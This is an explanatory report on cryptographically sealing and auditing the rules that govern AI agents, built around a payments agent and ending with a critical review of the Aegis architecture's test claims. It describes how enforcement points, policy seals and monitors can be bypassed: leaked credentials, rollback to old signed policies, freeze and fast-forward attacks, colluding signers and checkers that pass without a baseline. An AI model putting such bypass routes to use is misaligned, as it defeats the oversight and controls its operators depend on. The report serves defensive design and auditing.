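Rhodes and Kang ran a prototype on a single machine and gave it thousands of records, either of actions that had skipped the Gateway or of chains whose events had been replaced, reordered or deleted. The validator rejected all of them. They point out that it was built to do so, and that the result confirms the mechanism but not its security. The tests did not cover leaked credentials, which are the more serious threat because actions taken with them leave no record to validate. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which hardly matters for a payment. A typical run of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, but the documents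 and tool responses needed to replay a run can take up ten to a hundred times as much.

The design in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) also takes the credentials away from the agent, and adds evidence about the outside world. The agent first declares its intended action and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each containing that identifier and an expiry time, and a central hub checks them against the policy. To pay an invoice, the agent might need one statement from the warehouse that the goods have arrived and another from the accounts department that the bank account belongs to the supplier. The hub logs its decision with the statements, so an auditor can later check the facts the hub relied on and the rule it applied.

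A signature on such a statement doesn't make it true. If the warehouse confirms a delivery that never came, the payment goes through and the record shows nothing wrong. The hub governs only the actions the company has designated, so it doesn't cover a payment route the company forgot to list.

### TRACE

A company that invents its own receipt format has to supply every bank and auditor with software to read it. TRACE aims to provide a common format. Its records can cover several tool calls, so they complement receipts for single decisions. The sample record in version 0.1, a developer preview from June 2026, happens to describe a payments agent:

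| Part of the record | Contents in the sample | Standard used |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Time of issue and a public key | RATS and EAT, for attestation claims |
| Subject | payments-processor/prod | SPIFFE, for software identities |
| Model | Provider, name, version, digest of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, for lists of components |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | None listed |
| Policy | Digest, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | None listed |
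| Data class | Confidential | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Digest of the transcript, three calls | MCP or A2A, for calls to tools and other agents |
| Build | Builder, digest, level 2 | SLSA, for the origin of software |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR, for verifiers' results |
| Transparency | Link to a log entry | SCITT |

The policy digest identifies the exact rules recorded as being in force. The bank can compare it with the digest in the director's artifact to find out whether she approved those rules, but the bank needs the policy file to learn what they permit. The hardware evidence determines how far the bank can trust that those rules were in force. The chip's signed report should cover the policy digest itself, as it does in the cMCP gateway, or at least the software that wrote the digest into the record.

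The digest doesn't show that the three tool calls obeyed the policy, or that the agent made only three. To check the calls, an auditor needs to get the full transcript, hash it, compare the hash with the record and apply the policy to each call. The auditor should also check that the mode is "enforce".

The reliability of two other fields depends on who supplies them. The provider has to supply the digest of a hosted model's weights, and the verdict "affirming" gives the bank little assurance if the company ran the verifier.

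The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE, and credited its development to AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. The announcement originally assigned the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its article because the statements from the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE no longer mentioned the coalition.

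Two large chip makers support the format, which makes it more likely to work across different hardware, although both sell processors that it relies on. The Linux Foundation also cites nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks, but automated builds can download the same package many times a day, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations use it. The format may still change before version 1.0. TII says it is contributing protection against quantum computers so that records stay trustworthy for as long as companies must keep them. The sample record from June uses a P-256 key, which lacks that protection.

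### Proving compliance without showing the data

The auditor's fifth step requires the real requests, which the company may not want to show to a bank or a supplier. The proofs of compliance from *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* can keep the private data hidden. The method turns the policy's logical formula into an arithmetic expression that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it doesn't. An equation x = y becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A range check gives 0 for a number within the range and 1 for a number outside it.

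The payments policy allows a payment of at most 500 euros if it is also at most 200 euros or a person has approved it. With "approved" set to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the expression is:

```
F = R(amount ≤ 500) + R(amount ≤ 200) × (approved − 1)²
```

| Amount | Approved | F | Policy satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 euros | 0 | 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | Yes |
| 350 euros | 1 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | Yes |
| 350 euros | 0 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
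| 600 euros | 1 | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 | No |

The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short cryptographic proof that some private data makes F equal zero. It sends the proof with the proposed payment, the policy's identifier and the details of the approved verification key. The bank checks the proof before moving any money, without seeing who approved the payment or why.

The formula requires only that suitable private data exists, so if "approved" is just a number that the agent supplies, the agent can always supply 1. The formula must also require a valid signature from someone entitled to approve payments, which makes it longer and means the proof takes more computation to produce.

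Some rules can't be turned into formulas. To check "The invoice must look genuine", a program would first have to score the invoice, and the proof would then show that the score was high enough, not that the invoice was genuine. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* also acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the program translating the policy was free of errors. The implementation is unfinished, and the paper lists measuring the proofs' overhead as future work.

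A bank that required such a proof would no longer have to trust the company's enforcement point to apply the 500-euro limit. But the agent can't produce a valid proof for the 600-euro invoice, so the refusal would leave no certificate, and the company would still need a receipt to show that the agent had tried to make the payment.

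## Changing sealed parameters without breaking the seal

In January 2027 the finance director learns that two employees have approved false invoices for just under 500 euros, and she decides to lower the payments agent's limit to 300. The company replaces version 7 of the policy with version 8 and keeps the old file unchanged. If she edited version 7, it would no longer match the signed artifact. Signing the edited file as version 7 again would be worse, because two policies would share a number and the company would have overwritten the file whose digest is in December's receipts. An auditor needs that exact file to check those receipts.

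### From version 7 to version 8

An engineer copies the policy, changes the limit to 300 euros and the version to 8, and searches everything else for the old limit. The system prompt template may include an instruction not to propose payments above 500 euros. If that instruction stays, the agent will keep proposing 400-euro payments, and the enforcement point will refuse them. The company's regular test also needs changing, because it uses a fake 620-euro invoice, which both versions refuse. The new test should use a 400-euro invoice, which only the new version refuses.

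The director reviews the differences. She can also have the draft applied to last month's receipts. If 37 of the 412 permitted payments were above 300 euros, somebody will have to make about 37 payments a month by hand, and she should know that before she signs this:

```
{
  "type": "sealed-policy",
  "format": 1,
  "system": "payments-agent/production",
  "policy_version": 8,
  "replaces": "sha256:…",
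  "not_before": "2027-01-18T06:00:00Z",
  "not_after": "2027-04-18T06:00:00Z",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:…",
  "on_mismatch": "refuse_payments"
}
```

The new "replaces" field holds the digest of version 7's artifact, so nobody can later pass off a different version 7 as the predecessor.

The company then gets a timestamp, registers the artifact in the transparency log and sends it to the bank and the auditors. They need the new reference value before the switch, or the bank will reject the genuine agent on Monday morning. If a TPM guards the bank password, the company reseals the password too.

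At six o'clock on 18 January, the enforcement point pauses new requests, runs the start-up checks on version 8 and switches to all its settings at once. Loading them one by one could combine the new limit with the old prompt. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software updates, calls doing this deliberately a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker gets a machine to use files that never belonged together. If version 8 fails its checks, payments should stop, even though falling back to version 7 would be more convenient, because a fallback would let anyone keep the old limit by damaging the new file.

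Once the switch has worked, the director revokes version 7. The revocation command in the *agent-manifest* software records the manifest's identifier, the reason and the person responsible. Later checks then return REVOKED instead of VALID. The revocation also needs an effective time, because without one an auditor might reject every payment the agent had made since 1 December.

Some payments will be halfway through at six o'clock. The simplest rule is that the policy in force when the enforcement point sends a payment to the bank decides the matter:

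| State at the switch | What happens |
|---|---|
| The bank already has an instruction for 450 euros | It stands, and its receipt names version 7 |
| A person approved 400 euros at 5:50, but the payment hasn't gone out | The enforcement point refuses it under version 8 |
| A 250-euro invoice is waiting for approval | It keeps waiting, and version 8 applies once somebody approves it |

Each decision has to use one policy from start to finish. TUF has a similar rule for time. The updating program records the time once, at the start, so that a file can't expire in the middle of an update. If the director raises the limit instead, the agent shouldn't automatically retry the invoices it refused, because somebody may have paid them by hand since.

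### An old policy with a valid signature

Replacing version 7 doesn't invalidate its signature. An engineer who prefers the old limit can roll back to version 7 by copying it onto the server, which requires no key. Its signature, system name and dates will pass the checks until 1 March, 42 days after the switch.

The first defence is a counter that can only increase. The enforcement point uses it to store the highest version it has accepted, and rejects anything lower. An ordinary file is a poor place for the counter because restoring an old backup would also restore the old number. A TPM can hold a counter that software can raise but not lower. Some chips permanently burn a fuse for each step, but they have a limited number of fuses. The RP2350 microcontroller allows 48 steps, enough for 12 years of quarterly policy updates but less than a year of weekly ones.

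Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a security counter separate from the version number. Developers raise the counter when a release fixes a security flaw, and the device then rejects earlier releases. The payments company could raise such a counter when it lowers the limit but not when it rewords the prompt, so that it can quickly return to the old wording. But with only four versions a year, signing the old wording again as version 9 is hardly more work and leaves a clearer record.

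A counter works only if the software checks it correctly. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements TUF. For most of its files, go-tuf compared the new version number with zero instead of the last trusted number, so the check always passed until version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw. The company can test its own software by offering version 7 to a test machine that has already loaded version 8, which should reject it.

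Somebody with a stolen signing key could also use the version counter to block genuine policies. If they sign a policy numbered 1,000,000 and the enforcement point accepts it, the enforcement point will treat the genuine version 9 as a rollback. The Update Framework's *Security* lists this as a fast-forward attack. The Update Framework accepts only the next number in sequence for its most important file, which names the trusted keys. Under the same rule, a machine that has been switched off for a year would have to fetch every policy version it missed, but that is only about four versions if the policy changes four times a year.

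The counter also can't protect against a version that never arrives. An attacker who blocks delivery of version 8 keeps the limit at 500 euros, and the enforcement point receives no sign that an update is missing. TUF limits this freeze attack by letting trust expire unless somebody renews it. If every policy expired after a week, the attack could last a week at most, but the director would have to sign 52 times a year.

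TUF avoids this by using offline keys to sign the content and an online key to automatically sign frequent, short statements of what is current. The payments company could have a server sign "current version: 8" every day. Someone who stole the server's key could delay news of version 9 but couldn't write a policy, and the counter would reject a statement that named version 7. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures heartbeats and considers them by far the most controversial part of the framework, because the threat they address is fairly narrow. The threat is broader for a payments agent, because anyone who profits from the old limit has a motive to hold back the new one.

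With a revocation list, the director can also withdraw a policy before it expires, even if she has no replacement ready. The three defences behave differently on a machine without a network connection:

| Defence | Protection while offline | Cost while offline |
|---|---|---|
| Rising counter | Rejects versions older than the newest one loaded | None, but the machine can't learn of a newer version |
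| Short validity | Ends the use of an old policy on a known date | The agent stops on that date even if no rule has changed, and the machine needs a clock that nobody can turn back |
| Revocation list | Rejects the versions on the last list received | The company has to stop the agent or trust an ageing list |

A daily statement suits a server in an office, where a day without a connection is rare and somebody will notice it. On a ship that may be out of contact for three weeks, the same rule would stop the agent on the second day. A month's validity and a hardware counter make more sense there, but the owner has to accept that a withdrawn policy may stay in use until the ship reconnects.

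### How many people have to sign

All of this still depends on the director. If she commits fraud or loses control of her key, version 9 can allow any amount. The company could instead appoint N signers and require q signatures for each amendment. Assume that up to f signers are compromised and may sign anything, including two contradictory policies, or refuse to sign.

In the worst case, all f compromised signers support an amendment. At least q − f of its signatures still come from honest signers, so q ≥ f + 1 guarantees at least one honest signature.

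If two conflicting amendments each have q signatures from a pool of N people, at least 2q − N people signed both, which an honest signer won't do. If 2q − N is greater than f, those people can't all be compromised, so the two amendments can't both pass.

Finally, the compromised signers may refuse every request. The N − f honest signers can still change the rules if q is no greater than their number. The three conditions are:

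```
an honest signer behind every amendment:   q ≥ f + 1
no two conflicting amendments:             2q − N > f
change stays possible:                     q ≤ N − f
```

With five signers, one of them compromised, the choice between three and four signatures matters:

| Condition | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| q ≥ 2 | Met | Met |
| 2q − 5 > 1 | Not met, since 6 − 5 = 1 | Met, since 8 − 5 = 3 |
| q ≤ 4 | Met | Met |

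The three-of-five quorum in Mazzocchetti's Aegis therefore lets one compromised signer help approve two conflicting versions. If the signers are A to E and E is compromised, A, B and E can sign a version 8 with a limit of 300 euros while C, D and E sign another version 8 with a limit of 3,000. Both have three valid signatures. If the company requires four signatures, any two groups of signers share at least three people, so at least two honest people would have to sign both versions.

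The second and third conditions together require N to be greater than 3f. Four signers with q = 3 can therefore withstand one compromised signer, but withstanding two requires seven signers with q = 5.

A higher q also makes amendments easier to block. If four of five signatures are required, one hostile signer and one absent signer are enough to block every amendment, whereas the remaining three could still pass one if only three were required. A company that worries more about delay could require three signatures and have the transparency log reject a second version 8. The log would then provide the protection that the second condition doesn't. In the Weight Custody Manifest, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, builder and custodian both sign, so N and q are both 2 and any change to the release policy needs both signatures. Either party can therefore block every change, which may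 be what two companies with a contract want.

The verifier has to count the people who signed rather than the signatures. TUF counts each key only once toward the required number, because otherwise one signer could reach it alone by signing repeatedly. The formulas also assume that f, the number of compromised signers, is known. If all five keys are in the same cloud account, a single break-in raises f from zero to five. A signer who approves every change without checking it is hardly better than a compromised one.

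Some changes can require fewer signatures than others. The payments company could require four signatures to raise the limit and two to lower it, since two still guarantee at least one honest signer. That rule belongs in the sealed policy, and changing it should take four signatures. Otherwise two people could rewrite the rule and then raise the limit.

### Replacing a key

Most keys change for harmless reasons, such as a director leaving or a token breaking. In TUF, verifiers pin a small set of root keys, whose holders sign a file that lists the keys for everyday work. If the payments company did this, with, say, three board members holding the root keys, the bank could accept a new finance director's key without pinning anything new.

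Replacing the root keys requires signatures from both the old and new keys. If the first root file requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second file needs at least two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. The old signatures show that the previous holders agreed to the handover, and the new ones show that their successors control the listed keys, which catches a mistyped key before it locks everyone out. If a verifier has only the first file and receives the fourth, it checks the second against the first, the third against the second, and the fourth against the third. The intermediate files can be expired, but the last one must be current.

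Suppose a thief copies the director's key in February and signs a version 9 with a limit of 50,000 euros. The board members issue a root file that no longer lists her key. This stops the thief, but it also stops the agent, because version 8 was signed with the same key. The director therefore has to sign the current rules again with her new key. If the thief used a very high version number, the enforcement point also has to reset its version counter. TUF does something similar, deleting stored version information when certain keys change. The enforcement point still rejects version 7 after the reset, because the key that signed it is no longer on the list.

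Because the thief can backdate a policy, the theft also casts doubt on every older artifact that lacks a trusted timestamp from before the theft. The revocation notice should state when the theft probably happened, and it should be signed with a different key, because otherwise the thief could issue notices too.

If attackers get enough root keys to meet the threshold, their signatures can't be distinguished from the owners'. The company then has to deliver new keys by another route, such as a visit to the bank. TUF's specification says that it is safest to assume the attackers already control the affected machines, and that recovering safely is nearly impossible. Losing too many keys is less serious because nobody can sign forged files, although the company can't sign genuine ones.

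### Emergencies and overrides

The sealed policy can allow any of three on-call employees to suspend the agent's payments, while only the director can resume them. Suspending payments makes the agent safer, so it doesn't require the director's signature. Suppose that on a Sunday night, while the director is on a plane, the bank reports forty payments of 190 euros each to a supplier nobody recognises. An on-call employee can suspend payments without waiting for her. A mistaken suspension would delay payments by a night.

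Emergencies that seem to require loosening the agent's rules are harder to handle. For example, a heating company may threaten to cut off the building unless it receives 2,400 euros by midnight. It is usually best for an authorised person to pay through the bank's website and leave the agent's rules unchanged. If the agent itself has to act, two people could sign a permit for one payment to one account that expires within an hour and produces its own receipt. The company should count how often people use these permits, because engineers with a backlog will soon find that a permit is quicker than a review.

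Designers disagree about whether anyone should be able to lift a seal. Mazzocchetti takes the strict view that no one should. When the verification component in Aegis finds a breach, the system halts and no administrator can intervene ("No override is permitted"). The case for this is strong, because an override is a way around the seal and attackers will look for it first. If an amendment takes four signatures but an override takes one, the rules are in practice only as safe as that one key. Honest people with override powers also come under pressure from a manager with a deadline or a convincing caller.

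The opposing argument is that the people who write the rules make mistakes. A payments policy might wrongly block a hospital's supplier of medicines, or a faulty check might report a breach that never happened. If nobody can lift the seal, the mistake stays in force for as long as the system runs. Sealed rules could even prevent people from correcting a system that is doing harm. Mazzocchetti concedes part of this argument, acknowledging that a written policy can oversimplify contested norms, that amendment rules can be badly designed, and that the approvers may collude. Aegis also allows a quorum to restart a halted system.

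Separating overrides that stop a system from those that give it more power resolves much of the disagreement. Stopping the system should be easy and should work whatever the policy contains. Giving it more power should require an amendment with all the required signatures, even if that takes until Monday. This works for the payments agent because a stopped agent does little harm. It works less well for a system that patients or a power grid depend on, which needs a safe reduced mode as well as an off switch.

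The same dispute arises over hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a small "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor could enforce rules about what the chip may compute, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set and update these rules. In *flexHEG*, a talk on these chips, Davidad wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes so governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. Machines without an internet connection would receive updates over a link that lets no data out. He also wants "a quorum to change the quorum", so that a few countries could start the scheme and others could join without new hardware.

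Davidad would allow some updates to rule out certain future rules forever. Owners could then be sure that nobody would later use the mechanism against them in those ways. But nobody could undo such a restriction, so if the part it protects had a security flaw, the signers couldn't repair it. When the signers are governments and four of five must approve an amendment, any two can block it, even if it would close a loophole they are secretly using. These chips are still a proposal, and early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

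### What the law counts as a change

A correctly signed amendment can still require a regulator's approval or a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the systems on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

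Recital 128, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The payments agent is probably not a high-risk system. But suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, with a sealed rule that a person must review every rejection. Letting the agent reject the lowest-ranked tenth by itself would weaken the human oversight that the Act requires, so an unplanned change of this kind would probably need a new assessment, while correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt wouldn't. Moving to a newer model falls between these cases, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the definition as too vague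 to give organisations certainty.

*Article 96* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the question. The Commission's AI Office was still working on them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives providers more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

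A provider can compare two sealed, signed versions of its policy to show exactly what it changed and when. The comparison doesn't settle whether the change was substantial, or reveal a substantial modification that comes from an unannounced change to a hosted model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application.

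For example, the plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as the software finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Sealing the plan and the test set's digest before the first retraining would make it harder to lower the target or swap the test images later.

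The payments company could use the same idea without any regulator. In its next policy, the director could seal a range of 100 to 300 euros and let the head of accounts change the limit within it, with a signed record of each change. A limit of 301 euros would still need a new version.

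## Judging a claim that a system is sealed

Suppose the payments company writes to its bank that its agent "runs under cryptographically sealed rules". That could describe a signed policy with an outside witness, or a file that an engineer hashed once and never looked at again. The bank's auditor, a buyer or a regulator couldn't tell which from the wording alone.

### Six questions

The order of the questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers worthless. If the seal doesn't cover the payment limit, it doesn't matter who signed the seal or how often the company checks it.

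| Question | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the seal cover? | The signed artifact, the policy itself and a list of what they leave out, so that the auditor can recompute the digest | "All governance settings" |
| 2. Who holds the signing key? | The signers' names and roles, how they store their keys, and the public key from a separate source | A public key that comes with the file |
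| 3. Who takes the measurement? | Where the measuring program runs and who can change it; a hardware report containing the auditor's own nonce if the operator might cheat | A screenshot of the operator's dashboard |
| 4. What can bypass the enforcement point? | Every credential, tool and network route that could produce the same effect, with the results of attempts to use them | "The agent has to go through our gateway" |
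| 5. What happens on a mismatch? | A live test on a copy of the system, with the log it produced | A document containing the words "fail closed" |
| 6. Who else holds the reference value? | The digest from a log, a regulator or a customer, obtained without the operator's help | A digest that the operator hands over during the visit |

The live test takes a few minutes. The auditor fetches the digest of policy version 8 from the transparency log, asks the company to change the limit in a test copy from 300 to 301 euros, and watches whether the agent starts. The auditor should then delete the reference value and try again. A checker should report an error when it has no reference value, but some don't.

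Some tools produce impressive certificates that leave all six questions unanswered. Microsoft's tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, *Compliance Verification & Attestation*, shows a report with grade A, 100% coverage and ten green ticks beside risks such as "Policy Bypass". In the tool's basic mode, a tick means only that Python could import the relevant module and find a component with the expected name. A company could install the toolkit, never write a policy and still get an A. The sample report contains a hash of its own contents but no signature, so anyone who edits the report can also replace the hash.

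The toolkit also has an evidence mode, which examines the loaded policy files, the registered tools and the destination of the audit records. In its strict setting, the check fails if this evidence is missing or weak. A buyer should ask for the report from this mode instead. It's still only a starting point, because the deployment under examination writes the evidence file.

### What voting machines show

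US election officials have faced questions like these for years, because they need to know whether the software on a voting machine is the version the government certified. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) requires an accredited laboratory to review the manufacturer's source code. The laboratory then makes the official build itself, using operating systems and other standard programs that it gets from third parties. The EAC's *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* compares the later check of a machine to having a trusted mechanic inspect a used car before you buy it.

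In Texas, the reference value reaches the county without passing through the manufacturer. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, the laboratory generates the trusted hashes, the EAC and the state keep copies, and the county requests them from the state. State law requires the county to check equipment when it arrives and a sample of each type before an election. The sample is ten machines or 5% of the machines of that type, whichever is fewer, so a county with 60 ballot-marking devices checks three.

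Checking three of 60 machines at random will catch a faulty update that went to all of them, but is much less likely to catch tampering with a few. If one machine has altered software, three checks have a 5% chance of finding it. If six do, the chance of finding at least one is about 27%. An operator with 60 copies of an AI agent has less reason to rely on sampling, since a program can hash the settings of all 60 in well under a second.

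The check has caught at least one serious problem. Texas examiners found that Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US maker of voting machines, had used an uncertified USB method to install updates on some of its touchscreen machines. WhoWhatWhy reported from state documents that the installed software failed hash validation because it didn't match the certified version, and that a federal investigation followed.

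In 2020 another Texas examiner, Brian Mechler, found that the ES&S checking tool reported a match when the reference hash was missing, as Appel and Greenhalgh explain in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* points out that officials had been relying on this tool to confirm that nobody had altered the software since certification.

Appel and Greenhalgh also report that ES&S told its technicians to create "golden" hashes from the first installation and compare later ones with those, so whatever the company installed first would always pass. Under the sales contract, the customer lost the warranty unless ES&S ran the acceptance test itself. Federal certification had missed the faulty tool. Greenhalgh quotes an earlier warning from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for the US Congress, that the EAC had no standard criteria for evaluating such tools.

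Texas already had a better source for its reference. Mechler reports that for the 2020 examination, the state got the certified software directly from the federal test laboratory, and ES&S staff installed those files while the examiners supervised. In an advisory, the Texas Secretary of State (2022) tells counties to check their machines against the hash from federal certification.

Both of the tool's weaknesses have counterparts in software for AI agents. Microsoft's integrity checker creates its baseline from the files that are currently installed. If nobody supplies a baseline, the checker reports a pass as long as it can import the modules. Microsoft openly describes this second case as a quick test of the installation, but a buyer who sees only "Passed: True" needs to ask what the checker compared and who made the baseline.

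Texas counties also differ in whether they use a voting system's own software to measure it. Under federal rules, it should be possible to check a system without using the software installed on it. For one older ES&S version, officials start the workstation from a separate Ubuntu disc before hashing its files. For a newer version, they start it with its own operating system, which takes far fewer steps but makes the result depend on the system under test. Some machines from Hart, another manufacturer, calculate their own hashes and save them to a USB drive. The machine in VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* also generates its own hash, then displays it as a QR code that an official checks on a phone. The phone makes the comparison easy, but an auditor would still have to ask what prevents altered software from displaying the certified value.

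Even a reliable check needs people who know what to do with the result. If the hashes don't match, the Texas course tells officials to make sure they have the right reference file, repeat the steps and contact the vendor or the state. The list doesn't include taking the machine out of service. The course also says that a SHA-256 value has 32 characters, although its own example correctly has 64. An official who relied on the wrong number might compare only half the value.

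Casino regulators use a similar method for slot machines. A laboratory records digests of the approved game programs, and inspectors can compare a machine on the casino floor with that record. The check also depends on the inspectors being honest. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged the kind of slot machines he was employed to check.

The most useful lesson from voting is that nobody can ever be completely sure what software a voting system contains, however good its security, as Appel (2025) advises Texas in *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System*. Officials therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the machines, such as a hand count of a random sample of paper ballots. They also feed in test ballots with known totals. The Texas Secretary of State's *Report of Examination of Dallas County Voting Systems* records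 three such tests alongside the hash validation. For the payments agent, the bank statement corresponds to the paper ballots, and a fake 400-euro invoice corresponds to the test ballots.

### Aegis

Aegis, the architecture with the "Immutable Ethics Policy Layer", is a good system to try the questions on because the claims made for it are among the strongest in this field. It governs Civitas, an agent based on a language model. Adam Mazzocchetti wrote the paper that reports the tests of Aegis. He also owns the rights to Aegis and founded SPQR Technologies, the company that built it.

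The policy layer holds the rules that people have written for the agent. When the system starts, a procedure called the Genesis Lock ties together the machine's hardware identity, the signed policy and the public key of a founding authority. If they don't verify, nothing runs. After that, each action goes through the following loop:

1. The Ethics Verification Agent compares the proposed action with the policy.
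2. The software estimates how uncertain the judgement is and compares the estimate with a threshold α.
3. If the action complies and the uncertainty is below α, the Enforcement Kernel Module lets it out. The Immutable Logging Kernel records a "Proof of Conduct", a zero-knowledge proof that the action complied.
4. Otherwise, the enforcement module locks the system, issues a signed shutdown certificate and seals the log.

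Three of five validators must approve any change to the policy. The system then seals the new version and repeats the Genesis Lock before it resumes work. The validators are software agents, and Mazzocchetti describes them as deliberating like a constitutional court.

An auditor should check what the seal covers. The paper lists the policy, the Genesis Lock, the shutdown procedure and the enforcement code as fixed, and model weights and "operational thresholds" as things a quorum can change. The auditor should find out which list includes α, because raising it would allow actions that the system is less sure about, without any change to the policy. The auditor would also need the policy used in the tests, which the paper doesn't print.

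*Who holds the key?* The paper uses the name "Auctor" for both the founding authority and each of the five validators, so it's hard to tell who controls the key that seals a new policy. Validators rotate every 10,000 decisions to make them harder to capture, but Mazzocchetti doesn't say who runs them. If SPQR runs all five, a single break-in could compromise the whole quorum.

Mazzocchetti states that safety holds with up to ⌊(N − 1)/3⌋ faulty validators, which is one when N is 5. Tolerating one faulty validator requires four approvals, by the same arithmetic as for amendment signers. With only three, two conflicting policies could both pass. Aegis links its state changes in sequence, which may stop one machine from accepting both policies, but two machines could each accept a different one. In Mazzocchetti's demonstration session, three validators approved and one recused itself, so requiring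 four approvals would have reversed the result.

*Who takes the measurement?* The verification agent runs on the system it checks. Mazzocchetti assumes an attacker who may have access to memory and files, and who could therefore try to alter the agent too. Hardware-rooted attestation would give outsiders some evidence that the agent has not been altered, but the paper lists it as future work.

*What can bypass the enforcement point?* As described, Aegis is harder to bypass than most designs for agents. The enforcement module handles text, tool calls, network traffic and file writes, and the operating system intercepts attempts to use other routes. But the paper reports no trial in which anyone tried to bypass the module.

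*What happens on a mismatch?* The system shuts down, and only a quorum can restart it. It's less clear what happens when a single action breaks a rule, because the printed loop always locks the system, while in the trials the agent could also have an action vetoed and carry on. The controls blocked 12.3% of episodes, so an agent that locked at the first refusal would have stopped after about eight episodes on average.

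One test of the claim is who else holds the reference value. Aegis publishes the new policy's hash after every amendment, which passes this test if someone outside the company keeps those hashes. The source code isn't public. The supplementary files contain logs and digests of proofs, and a reader can use a digest to recognise a proof but not to check it.

### What the Aegis trials measured

The tests had two parts. In the first, Mazzocchetti changed the policy's hash while the system was running and repeated this 100 times. Proof verification took a median of 238 milliseconds, and then the system shut down.

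The 238-millisecond figure is a time, not a detection rate. If Aegis caught all 100 changes, which the paper implies but doesn't state, its miss rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. All 100 trials used the same kind of tampering, and a changed hash is about the easiest kind to detect. They therefore provide little evidence about whether Aegis would catch an attacker who alters the checking program or overrides the policy after the software has hashed it. The paper measures from the mismatch or from a request for proof, so the 238 milliseconds may not include the time before anyone noticed the change.

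The second part compared Civitas under Aegis with an ungoverned agent on matched tasks. These are averages over five runs, except for the last row, which is a median:

| Measure | Civitas with Aegis | Ungoverned agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment retention" | 98.2% ± 0.7 | 65.7% ± 3.1 |
| Episodes blocked | 12.3% ± 1.4 | 0% |
| Episodes needed to recover from a disturbance | 2.3 ± 0.6 | 7.1 ± 1.2 |
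| Extra time to publish an action | 9.4 ms | None |

Alignment retention is the share of episodes in which the published behaviour stayed within the policy. The name could mislead, because if a blocked episode counts as a success, a system that blocked everything would score 100% whatever the agent's values were. Mazzocchetti doesn't say who or what judged the published behaviour.

Blocking explains at most 12.3 of the 32.5 percentage points between the two scores, because each blocked episode can prevent at most one violation. The choice of baseline is a likely explanation for the remaining gap of at least 20 points. Besides lacking Aegis, the ungoverned agent differed from Civitas in being "stateless", meaning that it kept nothing from one step to the next. A fair test would run Civitas with the controls switched off, and then with the same rules in an ordinary unsigned filter to show what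 the cryptography adds. The paper leaves comparisons with such filters to future work.

The two times are also hard to reconcile. Mazzocchetti defines the 9.4 milliseconds as the time needed to generate and verify a proof for each action, yet verification alone took 238 milliseconds in the tampering trials. Perhaps the shorter time is for a routine check and the longer one is for a full audit. A proof that takes less than ten milliseconds presumably covers something small, such as the policy check, rather than the language model's computation.

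Mazzocchetti's boldest claims go well beyond these results. He says the answer to whether the system can act outside its original rules is "always No." But in his own trials, 1.8% of episodes ended with behaviour outside the policy, or about 180 per trial if each of the 10,000 decisions counted as an episode. He also says that the design removes the need for external audit, but his limitations section asks for independent replication and admits that people still have to write the rules and decide what counts as evidence. Buyers should rely on that section for a description of the product.

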